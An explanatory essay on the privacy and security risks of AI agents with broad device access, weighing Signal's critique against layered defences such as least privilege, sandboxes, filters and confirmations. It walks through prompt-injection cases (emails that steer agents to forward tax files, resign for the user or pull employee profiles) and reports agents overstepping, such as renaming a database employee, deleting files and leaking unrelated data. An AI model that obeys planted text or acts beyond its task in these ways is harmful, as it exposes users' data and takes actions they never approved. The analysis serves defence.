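# Whether AI agents with broad control of a computer put users and their data at new risk

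## What AI agents can reach on a computer or phone

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening files, clicking or sending messages, to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers in text, an agent books the ticket or edits the spreadsheet itself, so it needs access to the files, apps and accounts involved. Some agents now have system-wide access, which means they can read or act across most of the apps, files and accounts on a device.

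People who work on privacy and security disagree about how much new risk agents with broad control of a computer create. Critics argue that system-wide access removes the separation between apps that privacy and security depend on. Others reply that the risks are familiar and that several layers of known engineering can manage them. To judge between these views, readers need to know something about how an agent works and what an operating system allows a program to access.

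### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program, called a harness, that converts the model's output into actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how the two interact. The harness sends Claude the user's request and a list of possible actions. The list currently has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point on the screen, typing and scrolling. Claude replies with an action, such as a left click at coordinates 512, 742. The harness performs the click and returns the result, often as a new screenshot, which Claude uses to choose the next action. This repeats without further input from the user until Claude sends a reply that contains no action. Anthropic calls this cycle the "agent loop", and OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide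 for its own models, describes the same cycle in five steps.

The model acts on the computer only through a harness, the software that carries out its actions with whatever permissions that software holds. A developer or an operating system can therefore impose limits there without relying on the model's judgement. Some of those limits are harder to place because Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. One batch can complete a multistep operation, so Anthropic tells developers who want human approval to check before each action. Anthropic also reports that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result.

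*Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists the inputs an agent can receive besides screenshots: the underlying structure of web pages, the descriptions of buttons and text that screen readers use, files, tool results and the agent's memory of earlier steps. It models the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), in which the action aₜ at step t depends on the agent's internal state hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is always partial, since a window may change after the screenshot or a permission prompt may appear after the agent has begun its plan. The user's wishes, ordinary page content and a stranger's text can also arrive in the same stream. This mixture makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent reads text planted in something such as an email or web page and follows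 it as if it were an instruction.

### Booking a concert

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has used an everyday errand to show how much access an agent needs. In the version in TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, a user asks an agent to book a concert and let some friends know. If there are two friends and the user has not yet picked the concert, the errand breaks down roughly as follows.

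| Step | What the agent reads | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a free evening | The calendar | Open the calendar |
| Find a concert | Web pages written by strangers | Operate the browser |
| Log in to the ticket site | A saved password or an open session, perhaps a one-time code from the inbox | Act as the user on that site |
| Pay | Card number and billing address | Fill in the form and confirm the purchase |
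| Note the date | The booking confirmation | Write to the calendar |
| Tell two friends | Contacts and the existing conversation | Send messages in the user's name |

An agent built according to OpenAI's guide would stop to ask the user at least twice, before confirming the payment and before sending the messages. It could log in without asking again if the user had clearly allowed this in the original request. It would need the user's explicit approval, given beforehand or on the spot, to type the card number, because OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it. OpenAI's confirmation lists cover actions and disclosures, but not reading the calendar or scrolling through the conversation with the friends, so an agent could read a good deal before the user saw a prompt.

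Whittaker says the agent would need "something that looks like root permission", root being the account that may do anything on a system. This overstates what the errand requires, which is access to one month of the calendar, one payment and one message to each of two people. A system that enforced least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its present task needs, would grant that much and withdraw it afterwards. Her description is closer to the access agents often have in practice. An agent that operates the user's everyday browser can use every account the user is still logged in to, including those for the bank and the employer's network, though the errand requires none of them. Security engineers call this extra access ambient authority, meaning access a program has because of who is running it, whether or not the task requires it.

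### Four routes to a person's data

An agent might reach a user's calendar through a connector, a link to an online account that the user approves by logging in. The data then comes from the service's servers, so the agent doesn't need access to the device. ChatGPT works this way when it books a restaurant table through Yelp, a feature added in August 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*. The service decides which operations a connector offers, so access can be narrow, but an email connector that covers the whole mailbox gives the agent access to years of correspondence, including password-reset messages for other accounts.

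Programmers' agents mostly work through files and commands rather than clicks. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run in a terminal, a window for typing instructions to the operating system, where they can open and change files and start other programs. A mistaken command can do more damage than a mistaken click because, as Chen and colleagues point out, commands usually carry more direct authority over files, networks and running programs. They also note that a command is often easier to log and audit than a series of clicks.

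Agents that read the screen can work with almost any app, including those that offer no connector. Codex gained this ability in April 2026, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). Such agents usually rely on the accessibility permission, which lets an app read what other apps display and operate their controls. Operating-system makers created it for assistive software, such as screen readers for blind users, which need this access. An agent with the permission can reach whatever the user can open, and Chen and colleagues note that a small error in the coordinates makes the agent click the wrong thing.

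The remaining route is through AI assistants that companies build into their operating systems. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that advises journalists on digital security, names Apple Intelligence on Macs and iPhones, Copilot on recent Windows computers and Gemini on many newer Android devices. Users do not install these assistants and cannot always remove them easily. The foundation says Apple Intelligence is simple enough to turn off, but Gemini on Android is much harder.

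Many products combine routes. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, spread quickly among developers in early 2026. *AgentOS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a permanent background program that connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and Slack, manages calendars, browses the web, reads and writes files and runs terminal commands. A program like that can reach everything in the concert table, except perhaps the card number, as soon as its owner finishes setting it up.

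### How many people use agents

The largest published user figures are for OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. By October, Codex and ChatGPT Work, the company's agent for office tasks, together had more than 40 million, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). The two figures are not fully comparable, because in July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Part of the rise therefore reflects an additional product and Codex's move into a much more widely used app. Neither figure measures how many users connected their email or let the agent control their screen.

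Only a minority of the general public still uses AI agents. In a June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults for the public relations firm Channel V Media, 8% used agentic AI, and 40% would hand at least one everyday task to an agent. Rijo cautions that the firm sells help with appearing in AI answers and did not disclose how it had explained agents to respondents. Half of American adults used chatbots that month, according to a Pew Research Center poll reported in *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026).

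Australians were warier in an October survey of 1,442 adults, in which 26% would consider a personal agent and 51% would not (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). Half would not let an agent carry out any of ten common activities without checking with them first. Only a quarter would let an agent add items to a shopping list unsupervised, and that was the most popular of the ten.

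### What operating systems keep apart

Phone operating systems are designed to keep each app from reading another app's data, a practice called app isolation. Apple places every third-party iPhone app in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the app can reach. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that each app gets its own home directory, at a location the system picks at random during installation, and can reach information outside it only through operating system services. An agent from another company therefore cannot open the Messages app's files directly. It has to use those services or get data through connectors, which bypass the phone.

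Android achieves a similar result differently. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that the system gives each app its own user ID, as though each app were a different person sharing the computer, and that the kernel, the core of the operating system, stops one app from reading another's data. However, users can grant an installed app the accessibility permission. An agent with that permission can read another app's screen without needing access to its files.

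Desktop computers have traditionally had looser permissions, which separate one user from another but do little to separate one user's programs. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025), an overview on a site about Mac software, explains that a Mac app runs with the full privileges of the person who opened it, so a photo editor once had the same access to the user's mail as the mail program. This is a clear example of ambient authority. Windows still works largely this way for ordinary desktop programs, which can open the user's documents without asking but need an administrator's approval to change the system itself.

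macOS now requires apps to get the user's agreement before they open files in Documents, Downloads, the Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Apps also need permission to use accessibility and automation features, which could otherwise let them get around these protections. A broader permission, Full Disk Access, lets an app read nearly everything on a Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history. *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*, a checklist item from the security firm Tenable, advises granting it only to apps that come from verified developers and have an operational need for it, such as security monitoring. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* notes that adding an app to the Full Disk Access list is usually the simplest way to fix problems with individual folders, but that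 doing so habitually can leave many apps with access they do not need.

According to the same explainer, macOS applies Terminal's privacy settings to any program that runs inside Terminal. Someone who gave Terminal Full Disk Access two years ago to fix a backup script therefore also gives it to an agent they start there now, quite possibly without seeing a new prompt. Macs have a sandbox like the iPhone's, but it confines only apps whose developers built them to run inside it.

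All of these systems grant permissions to a program regardless of what it uses them for. That worked reasonably well when each app had a narrow function, such as managing a calendar. Liu and colleagues argue that once an agent holds a permission, the operating system cannot reliably distinguish legitimate use from malicious use, because both come from the same approved program. An agent that opens the inbox to find a ticket confirmation looks the same to the operating system as one that opens it to copy a password-reset link for a thief.

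### What encryption leaves open

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles each message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The companies and networks that carry the message cannot read it. The protection ends when the recipient's device unscrambles the message to display it, and any program with access to the screen can then read it too.

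When the agent in the concert example opens the conversation with the two friends, it reads what its user could read, so it doesn't need to break any encryption. Spyware could do the same, but here the user installs the software on purpose. The friends have no say in it, though they may have chosen an encrypted app for good reason. If the model runs on a company's servers, as the models behind most capable agents do, the harness sends the text or screenshot there so that the model can choose its next step. A conversation that the messaging company cannot read may then reach an AI company in readable form.

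### Three sources of harm

Harm can come from an outside attacker, from the agent's own error or from the company that runs the agent, and all three are possible in the concert errand. An attacker might hide text on a ticket page telling the agent to forward the user's inbox. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains its models to resist such commands and scans screenshots for them, but it still tells developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

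Even without an attacker, the agent might book the wrong Friday or send the message to a work group with a similar name. Liu and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an agent takes a vague request to "clean up my workspace" as a reason to permanently delete project files. A filter that catches hostile text wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because the only instruction came from the user.

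The company can also do harm while the agent works exactly as its makers intended. It may keep the calendar entries and messages that pass through its servers, or set defaults that suit its business better than its users. Tiwari and Whittaker, in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk on surveillance by agents, make this criticism most strongly of assistants inside the operating system, which they describe as infrastructure ultimately controlled by its developers rather than by users or the makers of other apps. Confining the agent to a few folders would limit the damage from an attack or a mistake, but it would not change what the company does with the data the agent sends back.

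## The view that system-wide access is itself the danger

Signal's leaders have made the fullest public case that system-wide access is dangerous in itself. Meredith Whittaker began making it at the SXSW festival in March 2025. That September, in an article for The Economist, she accused operating-system makers of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. In December she and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy and global affairs, gave the talk *AI Agent, AI Spy* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. She returned to the subject at Davos in January 2026 and on Signal's blog in November.

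Their main concern is agents inside the operating system, because an app has to run on whatever system Apple, Google or Microsoft supplies. Whittaker said in the December talk that for about 50 years developers could more or less safely treat that system as a standard set of tools. She thinks agents are ending that.

### From one errand to a broken promise

The argument starts from the claim that a useful agent needs data from many apps. In Whittaker's view, the more an agent can read, the more it can do, so a user who limits its access also limits its usefulness. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an example in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). A host wants an agent to arrange a business dinner for six. The host knows from texts when the guests are free, and from an old conversation that one of them has an allergy. An agent that has to find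 these facts must search messages that have nothing to do with the dinner, perhaps including one about the same guest's affair. Least privilege is harder to apply here than in the concert errand, because nobody knows beforehand which messages matter.

A narrower design is possible. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* that Meta says the assistant in its messaging apps cannot read messages unless users send them to it. That protects the other conversations, but the host would still have to do most of the work by finding the relevant texts and handing them over.

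The agent also has to read the data unencrypted. At SXSW, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, Whittaker said it would probably read every database "in the clear", and that a sufficiently powerful model would almost certainly run on a company's server. Apple's Private Cloud Compute addresses the worry about servers by processing requests on machines designed to stop even Apple from seeing the data, and Green thinks this probably keeps Apple and Google out. Whittaker replies, in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026), that such systems still let the provider decide how far the privacy guarantee extends.

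One program then holds data that used to be spread across separate apps. In a Dailymotion clip of the Davos interview, Whittaker says the agent brings everything into a shared context window, the text a model works from at a given moment. She calls the result a "data slurry". Some agents also keep a memory of useful facts between tasks. Green points out that this memory is a new and possibly very sensitive file, even if the agent could find the same facts by searching again.

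Anyone who hijacks or runs that program can get at everything it can access. Whittaker gave an example of a hijack in a July 2025 interview in Geneva, transcribed in dig.watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). An agent asks the user's friends when they can meet, and it follows an instruction in a hacker's message that arrives among the replies. Tiwari calls this a confused deputy problem, because an outsider tricks the agent into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. As an example of what the company running an agent can get, Whittaker said that an agent making a Spotify playlist can collect listening data that Spotify would never give a competitor.

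Whittaker and Tiwari conclude that an app maker can no longer keep its privacy promise. Signal can still encrypt messages soundly, but it cannot control what an agent does with them once they appear on the screen. Careful users cannot fully protect themselves either, because a recipient's agent can read a message without the sender knowing, as Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University in Morocco, points out in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* (2026). Whittaker and Tiwari's conclusion is too sweeping for devices on which no agent can reach Signal, but another participant's agent can still expose messages sent from those devices.

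### The "blood-brain barrier"

The blood-brain barrier is a lining of tightly joined cells that keeps most substances in the blood from entering the brain. Whittaker uses the term for the separation between the operating system and the apps that run on it. She said in Geneva that Signal can guarantee privacy on the apps' side, which she calls the application layer. An agent in the operating system receives permissions that extend into the apps, which she calls "breaking the blood-brain barrier".

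She also told her interviewer that she uses "root access" colloquially to mean very deep access across many apps, and that not all agents technically have root access.

The barrier was also always weaker than the metaphor suggests. An operating system draws every Signal message on the screen, so it could always have read them. App isolation kept other apps from reading the messages, but the operating system didn't read them largely because its maker chose not to interpret or store what it displayed. Tiwari and Whittaker come close to this point when they describe operating systems turning from relatively neutral managers of resources into active participants with goals. On this reading, agents change what the operating system does with access it already had. This is a more modest claim, but the problem is no easier for Signal to fix, because an app cannot control how the operating system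 uses that access.

### Errors over many steps

Whittaker argued that agents are unreliable, which is a problem even without an attacker. She called this point "a bit of a detour", since it doesn't directly concern security or privacy. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and all n steps of a task have to go right, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent would complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time. It would complete Whittaker's own example, a 30-step trip from Paris to a Berlin nightclub, about 21% of the time.

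The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, an agent with the same average accuracy will complete more tasks than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out recovery. An agent that picks the wrong date may see the mistake in its next screenshot and go back. If it repairs a share c of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success rises to (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ. With p still at 95%, this gives the following results.

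| Share of errors repaired | Success over 10 steps | Success over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 21% |
| Half | 78% | 47% |
| Four in five | 90% | 74% |

Whittaker backed up the arithmetic with a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who gave agents office tasks in a simulated company. The best models failed about 70% of the time. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents complete much longer tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents fail now.

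In one failure from that test, an agent could not find the employee it was supposed to message, so it tried to rename a different employee in the database to match. This attempted repair was worse than giving up. Some mistakes, such as sending a private message to the wrong group, cannot be undone. In the renaming case, access did matter, because an agent without permission to edit the employee database could only have failed to send the message.

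### Others who share the worry

Green reaches a similar position for a different reason. He grants that private servers may work as Apple intends, but argues that an agent that can only read data is of little use. To book a dinner, it has to search the web and write to people, and each query can reveal private information. It might send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful search model because that is the quickest way to find a restaurant. Those facts would leave the server even if all of its protections worked.

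Green worries about three parties that might exploit this: companies that want the queries for advertising, strangers who plant instructions in messages, and governments. An agent that sees everything could also report crimes, and Green thinks that getting a helpful agent to do so would mainly require changing its instructions. A reader commented on the post that Apple's agents have no access to the public internet and draw general knowledge from an index that Apple maintains, but gave no sources and was unsure how such an agent could book anything. If the reader is right, Siri is a poor example, but Green's argument still applies to agents that go online.

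*Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a benchmark called AgentDAM, in which agents leaked sensitive information irrelevant to their task. Standing instructions to the model did not fix the problem. These results support an important part of Signal's case, because they suggest that an agent with wide access will not reliably limit itself to what its task requires.

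Leathern, in *Rob's Notes 23 AI Agents and Privacy*, objects to the concentration of access, which he says makes each device a single point of surveillance and failure. This objection is older than language models. He recalls Microsoft pitching him a similar idea in 2002, its "Hailstorm" project, which would have stored people's personal information centrally and let them authorise automated services to act for them.

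### What Signal asks for

In her December talk, Whittaker compared Signal's demands to tourniquets, which stop the bleeding until the wound can be treated. She asked companies to stop deploying agents recklessly. She also wanted operating systems to block agents from apps by default, unless the developer declares in the app's manifest, a file describing the app to the system, that agents may inspect it. Her third demand was openness, with proper documentation for developers and a live log in plain language for users, with entries such as "agent captured screen". The talk's abstract adds that users should be able to allow or refuse AI access for each app, and that researchers who look for flaws need encouragement and protection.

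Writing for Internet Safety Labs, which produces safety labels for apps, LeVasseur (2026) supports Signal's demands in *AI Agent, AI Spy – Signal Talk from the 39th Chaos Communication Congress*, but does not expect much from openness. She fears a "transparency deluge" that people will not read, and doubts that logs help much when an agent's behaviour is so hard to predict.

In a blog post of November 2026, Whittaker asked for somewhat less than in December. The post said developers should have an easy way to opt their apps out of AI access, including screen reading, files and notifications, without crippling the app. The difference is in the default. If apps start out open to agents, a developer has to notice each new feature and act. Whittaker admitted in the talk that Signal might have been slower to spot Microsoft's Recall, which stores regular screenshots, had it not already been watching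 for such things, and a small company that makes a health app may well not be watching.

Apple had already given users some of this control in October, with a setting in iOS 27.2 that stops Siri from reading an excluded app's contents or what it shows on the screen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had campaigned for such a setting, welcomed it in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026). Android users can turn off Gemini's screen reading altogether but not for a single app, according to *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), a summary by the privacy site anoni.net. Neither company has given developers the simple control that Signal wants.

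Signal's app now blocks screenshots by default on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an AI assistant trying to capture the screen. Whittaker calls this protection incomplete, since an agent might still find Signal data among the device's files, and Signal cannot yet offer the protection on macOS. People who want to take screenshots have to turn it off. Tiwari said a similar block on Windows makes Signal very difficult to use with screen readers, because they rely on the same access as the AI feature the block was meant to stop.

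Developers could use a veto for purposes other than privacy. The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) reported that Amazon was suing Perplexity over alleged privacy vulnerabilities in Perplexity's shopping agent while developing shopping agents of its own. Spotify would have similar reasons to keep competitors' agents away from its listening data, even if its users wanted to share it.

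Whittaker has given different answers about whether better engineering could solve the problems she sees. In Geneva she called her objection "an implementation concern", and at Davos she said, "There are ways to do it better." But in the December talk she described the problems as fundamental and said none of the proposed measures resolved them. She argued that an agent confined to email would be safer but would no longer be the general assistant that companies advertise. Her case against system-wide access is therefore much stronger against a general assistant than against an agent built for one job.

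### Malware and backup programs

The best reply to Signal is that other software already has this access. Malware under a user's account on an ordinary desktop can read most of what the user can. A backup program with Full Disk Access copies the whole mailbox, and a screen reader can read out every message. End-to-end encryption never protected messages from any of these programs, so agents seem to add another program to trust rather than a new kind of danger.

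Tiwari and Whittaker did not directly address the comparison with backup programs, but their talk contains an answer. A backup program copies an email without acting on its contents. Tiwari argues that a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from information, so a stranger may be able to steer an agent just by sending a message it will read. An attacker using malware must first get it onto the device. Malware can also steal more when the operating system has already gathered a person's activity into a searchable archive. People try to remove malware, whereas agents arrive as features from the operating system's maker.

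This answer works, but it shifts the argument away from access alone. If agents are more dangerous than backup programs because outsiders can steer them, then the danger from outsiders comes from combining wide access with a model that follows planted text. An agent that reliably ignored such text would look much more like a backup program, although it could still make its own mistakes.

Even if that problem were solved, the company running the agent would still pose a risk. A backup service can store files without being able to read them, because only the customer holds the encryption key. But an agent's model needs readable text, so when it runs on a company's servers, the user depends on that company's safeguards and its choices about what to collect.

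## The view that the risks are familiar and can be managed

Planted text is dangerous when an agent has wide access and its model follows the text. People who consider this danger manageable mostly focus on one of these two conditions. Many security engineers would reduce access, which they think was already too broad before agents arrived. The companies that develop agents also limit access, but they train their models to resist planted text as well, and they argue that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

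### A deputy with two masters

The term "confused deputy", which Tiwari applied to agents, comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save them, Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that name for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to the file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

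The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and Tymshare and no way to indicate which it was using.

Simple repairs did not work well. The compiler could have refused to write to anything in that directory, but some people had good reason to put files there. It could have refused to write only to the billing file, but then someone would have had to update the program for every new sensitive file. Tymshare's engineers let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer who wanted debugging notes would have had to give the compiler a capability for the file that should receive them, so a customer without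 a capability for the billing records could not have had the notes written there.

A hijacked agent fits this pattern closely. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to summarise unread emails, one of which contains instructions to forward tax documents to an attacker. The attacker cannot open the mailbox, but the mail service accepts the agent's request because the agent has the user's permission. The attacker supplies only the text of an email, much as Tymshare's customer supplied only a file name.

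But the old remedy, capabilities, is harder to apply to an agent. Hardy's compiler used separate pieces of code for the statistics and the debugging notes, so an engineer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separation, so it may not keep track of whether the user's request or a stranger's email led to an action. Capabilities would still help if a program outside the model issued them. But an agent asked to read and answer emails would need capabilities for both, and a planted email could lead it to misuse them.

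### Least privilege and inherited access

The rule of least privilege also dates from the era of shared computers. Computer scientists formulated it in the 1970s for two main reasons. A program with few permissions does less damage when something goes wrong, and when someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The rule suits agents because nobody has to predict how the program will fail. If an agent can read one month of the calendar and nothing else, an attacker who hijacks it gets only that month, however persuasive the planted text was.

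A related rule from the same period was that programs should start with no access and gain it only by explicit permission. Signal applies this rule when it demands that operating systems keep agents out of an app unless the app's developer lets them in. Signal and the security engineers therefore want some of the same things, though they disagree about whether agents are the cause of the problem.

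Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes how teams end up breaking the rule. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the agent only has to look for faults. Later the team wants the agent to fix what it finds, so the agent needs permission to make changes. The team grants more access than the task needs instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, explicit roles and a fixed list of tools.

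Some consultants and security vendors mostly blame access that existed before the agent. Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren’t creating security problems, they’re revealing them* describes companies that copy permissions from one employee to the next, let people keep old access when they change jobs, and never review files shared "temporarily". An agent then brings up the buried information in searches and summaries.

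Cosgrove (2026) made the same case in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece for TechRadar in October. She is chief marketing officer of the security company Mimecast, according to its staff profile, *Adenike (Nikki) Cosgrove*. Mimecast argues that an agent works with somebody's credentials and access, so that person's risk profile carries over to it. Jackson (2026), in *Mimecast CEO*, quotes the chief executive, Ranjan Singh, as saying that "90% of risk is still tied to users", but the interview gives no source for the figure. Singh advises companies to find their risky users first, which he says will also uncover the agents those users run. He said that about 80 Australian and New Zealand customers had roughly 125 AI applications each, mostly without realising it.

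Mimecast sells a product that scores people and agents for risk, so it gains if customers see agents as an extension of the problem it already works on. The argument still has some merit, because an agent cannot open a file that its permissions exclude. But the summary of Cosgrove's article describes agents as amplifying existing risks, which implies that the total risk rises. An employee who had permission to open every salary file but didn't know where the files were posed little danger. That permission becomes much more dangerous when an agent can find the files in seconds.

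The argument also fits companies better than private users. It is appropriate for people to have access to all of their own email, but that access becomes excessive when they pass all of it to an agent. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, Instacart's security chief counts giving an agent all of one's access among the most dangerous things users do.

Few experts seem to think the risks are entirely familiar. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarized responses to a government consultation on agent security. In that summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations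 for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a response from the AI search company Perplexity, argue that agents change core assumptions about authority and about the separation of code from data. Tymshare's compiler, by contrast, never treated the text it was compiling as instructions to itself. This difference is a good reason to doubt that the threat is familiar, but not to abandon established defenses.

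The software developer Simon Willison (2026) endorsed a strict version of those remedies in August. He agreed that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox, with monitoring, restricted network access, and no access to home directories or login keys. A reader then pointed out that in the attack under discussion, the attacker had exploited the agent's working environment, and the agent had not followed any planted instruction. Willison accepted the correction and called the attack a "confused environment attack". Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not address such an attack, but a sandbox could limit the damage.

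### Why developers accept some risk

Developers start from the benefits of agents. In its response to the NIST consultation, Anthropic (2026) reported that its staff had become roughly two to three times as productive in a year, and that its lawyers now write evaluation scripts and its designers release code. It argued that much of this benefit would disappear if a person had to approve every action, because that person might as well do the task. On this view, the aim is to keep losses low, since preventing all of them would mean giving up most of the benefit.

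OpenAI compares planted instructions with fraud. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it was optimistic about reducing the risk. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) extends the comparison to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and some lies will succeed, so the employer uses software to cap each customer's refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI suggests giving an agent the same limits that a human in its job should have.

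The comparison is a good argument for limits outside the model, where the engineers would also begin, but a poorer guide to how much harm to expect. A message that fools one copy of a model may well fool every other copy, while a lie that works on one worker may not fool the next. Nobody can make a leaked mailbox private again, whereas a company can write off a fraudulent refund. Still, an agent that looks up train times without logging in to anything has little data to leak, so The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* is too broad in treating the admission as casting doubt on the whole vision of agentic AI.

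Few attackers seem to have tried prompt injection so far. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported no significant adoption by attackers, and Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that phishing and ransomware still paid most of them better. Both companies expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable data. The small number of attacks by then is therefore weak evidence that the defences work.

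### The layers

OpenAI found an attack that helps show what each defence has to do. An attacker sends the user an email that instructs the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while doing this, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf.

Developers first try to train the model to ignore such text. Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web content during training and rewards Claude for refusing them. OpenAI trained a separate model to write attacks. It tries each planted message on a simulation of the agent, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the message several times. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. The resignation email came from this process, and OpenAI has since given all users of its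 Atlas browser a retrained agent.

The next layer is a filter on what the agent reads. Anthropic scans all untrusted content for planted instructions and adjusts Claude's behaviour when it finds them. OpenAI also uses automated monitors, but warns that programs that sort inputs into malicious and harmless usually miss fully developed attacks. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and claimed the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. The email worked half the time in testing. To catch it, a filter would have to detect that the claim was false, often without the context needed to do so.

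If the resignation letter got past the model and the filter, a request for confirmation might still stop it, because OpenAI designs its agents to ask before they send an email. The user would see a letter to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply they expected. This safeguard works only if the user reads the request, and Instacart's security chief warns that people start approving requests without reading them. For sensitive sites such as banks, OpenAI added a "Watch Mode", in which the agent pauses when the user switches to another tab.

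Anthropic asks less of the user in its Chrome extension. Actions in the side panel are approved automatically by default, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Claude checks each action, carries out those it rates as lower-risk and blocks or pauses the others. Users can switch to approving actions themselves. The automatic check reduces privacy, since Anthropic can keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record.

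Limits on which sites and accounts an agent can use can protect users even when nobody notices an attack. In OpenAI's logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's accounts, so it would not have opened the inbox, but it could not have written the out-of-office reply either. Anthropic blocks some kinds of site, asks before Claude opens financial ones and lets organisations list the only sites it may visit. With a compatible password manager, Claude can use an account without receiving the password. OpenAI's Safe Url check is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and lets them decide whether to send it, or blocks the transfer. This check is better suited to stopping data theft than to stopping the resignation letter, which contains no secret and goes to someone the user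 really does write to.

Monitoring and bug bounties deal with attacks that get through. OpenAI looks for attacks across its services, imitates the attackers' methods in its own tests and quickly updates its monitors when it finds new ones. It also pays outside researchers who show a realistic way for planted text to expose users' data. *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced tools in October 2026 for monitoring risky agents and restricting their access. Measures like these mostly protect later users and may come too late for the first victim.

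Developers can also limit a feature's early release or leave it off by default. Anthropic first released Claude in Chrome to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to build safeguards before expanding access. The extension is still off by default in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If an owner turns it on there, Claude cannot open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy.

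### How much the layers add up to

If an attack has to get past several defences that fail independently, the share of attacks that succeeds is the product of the shares that each defence misses. For example, three defences that miss 10%, 10% and 50% of attacks would together let through only 0.5%.

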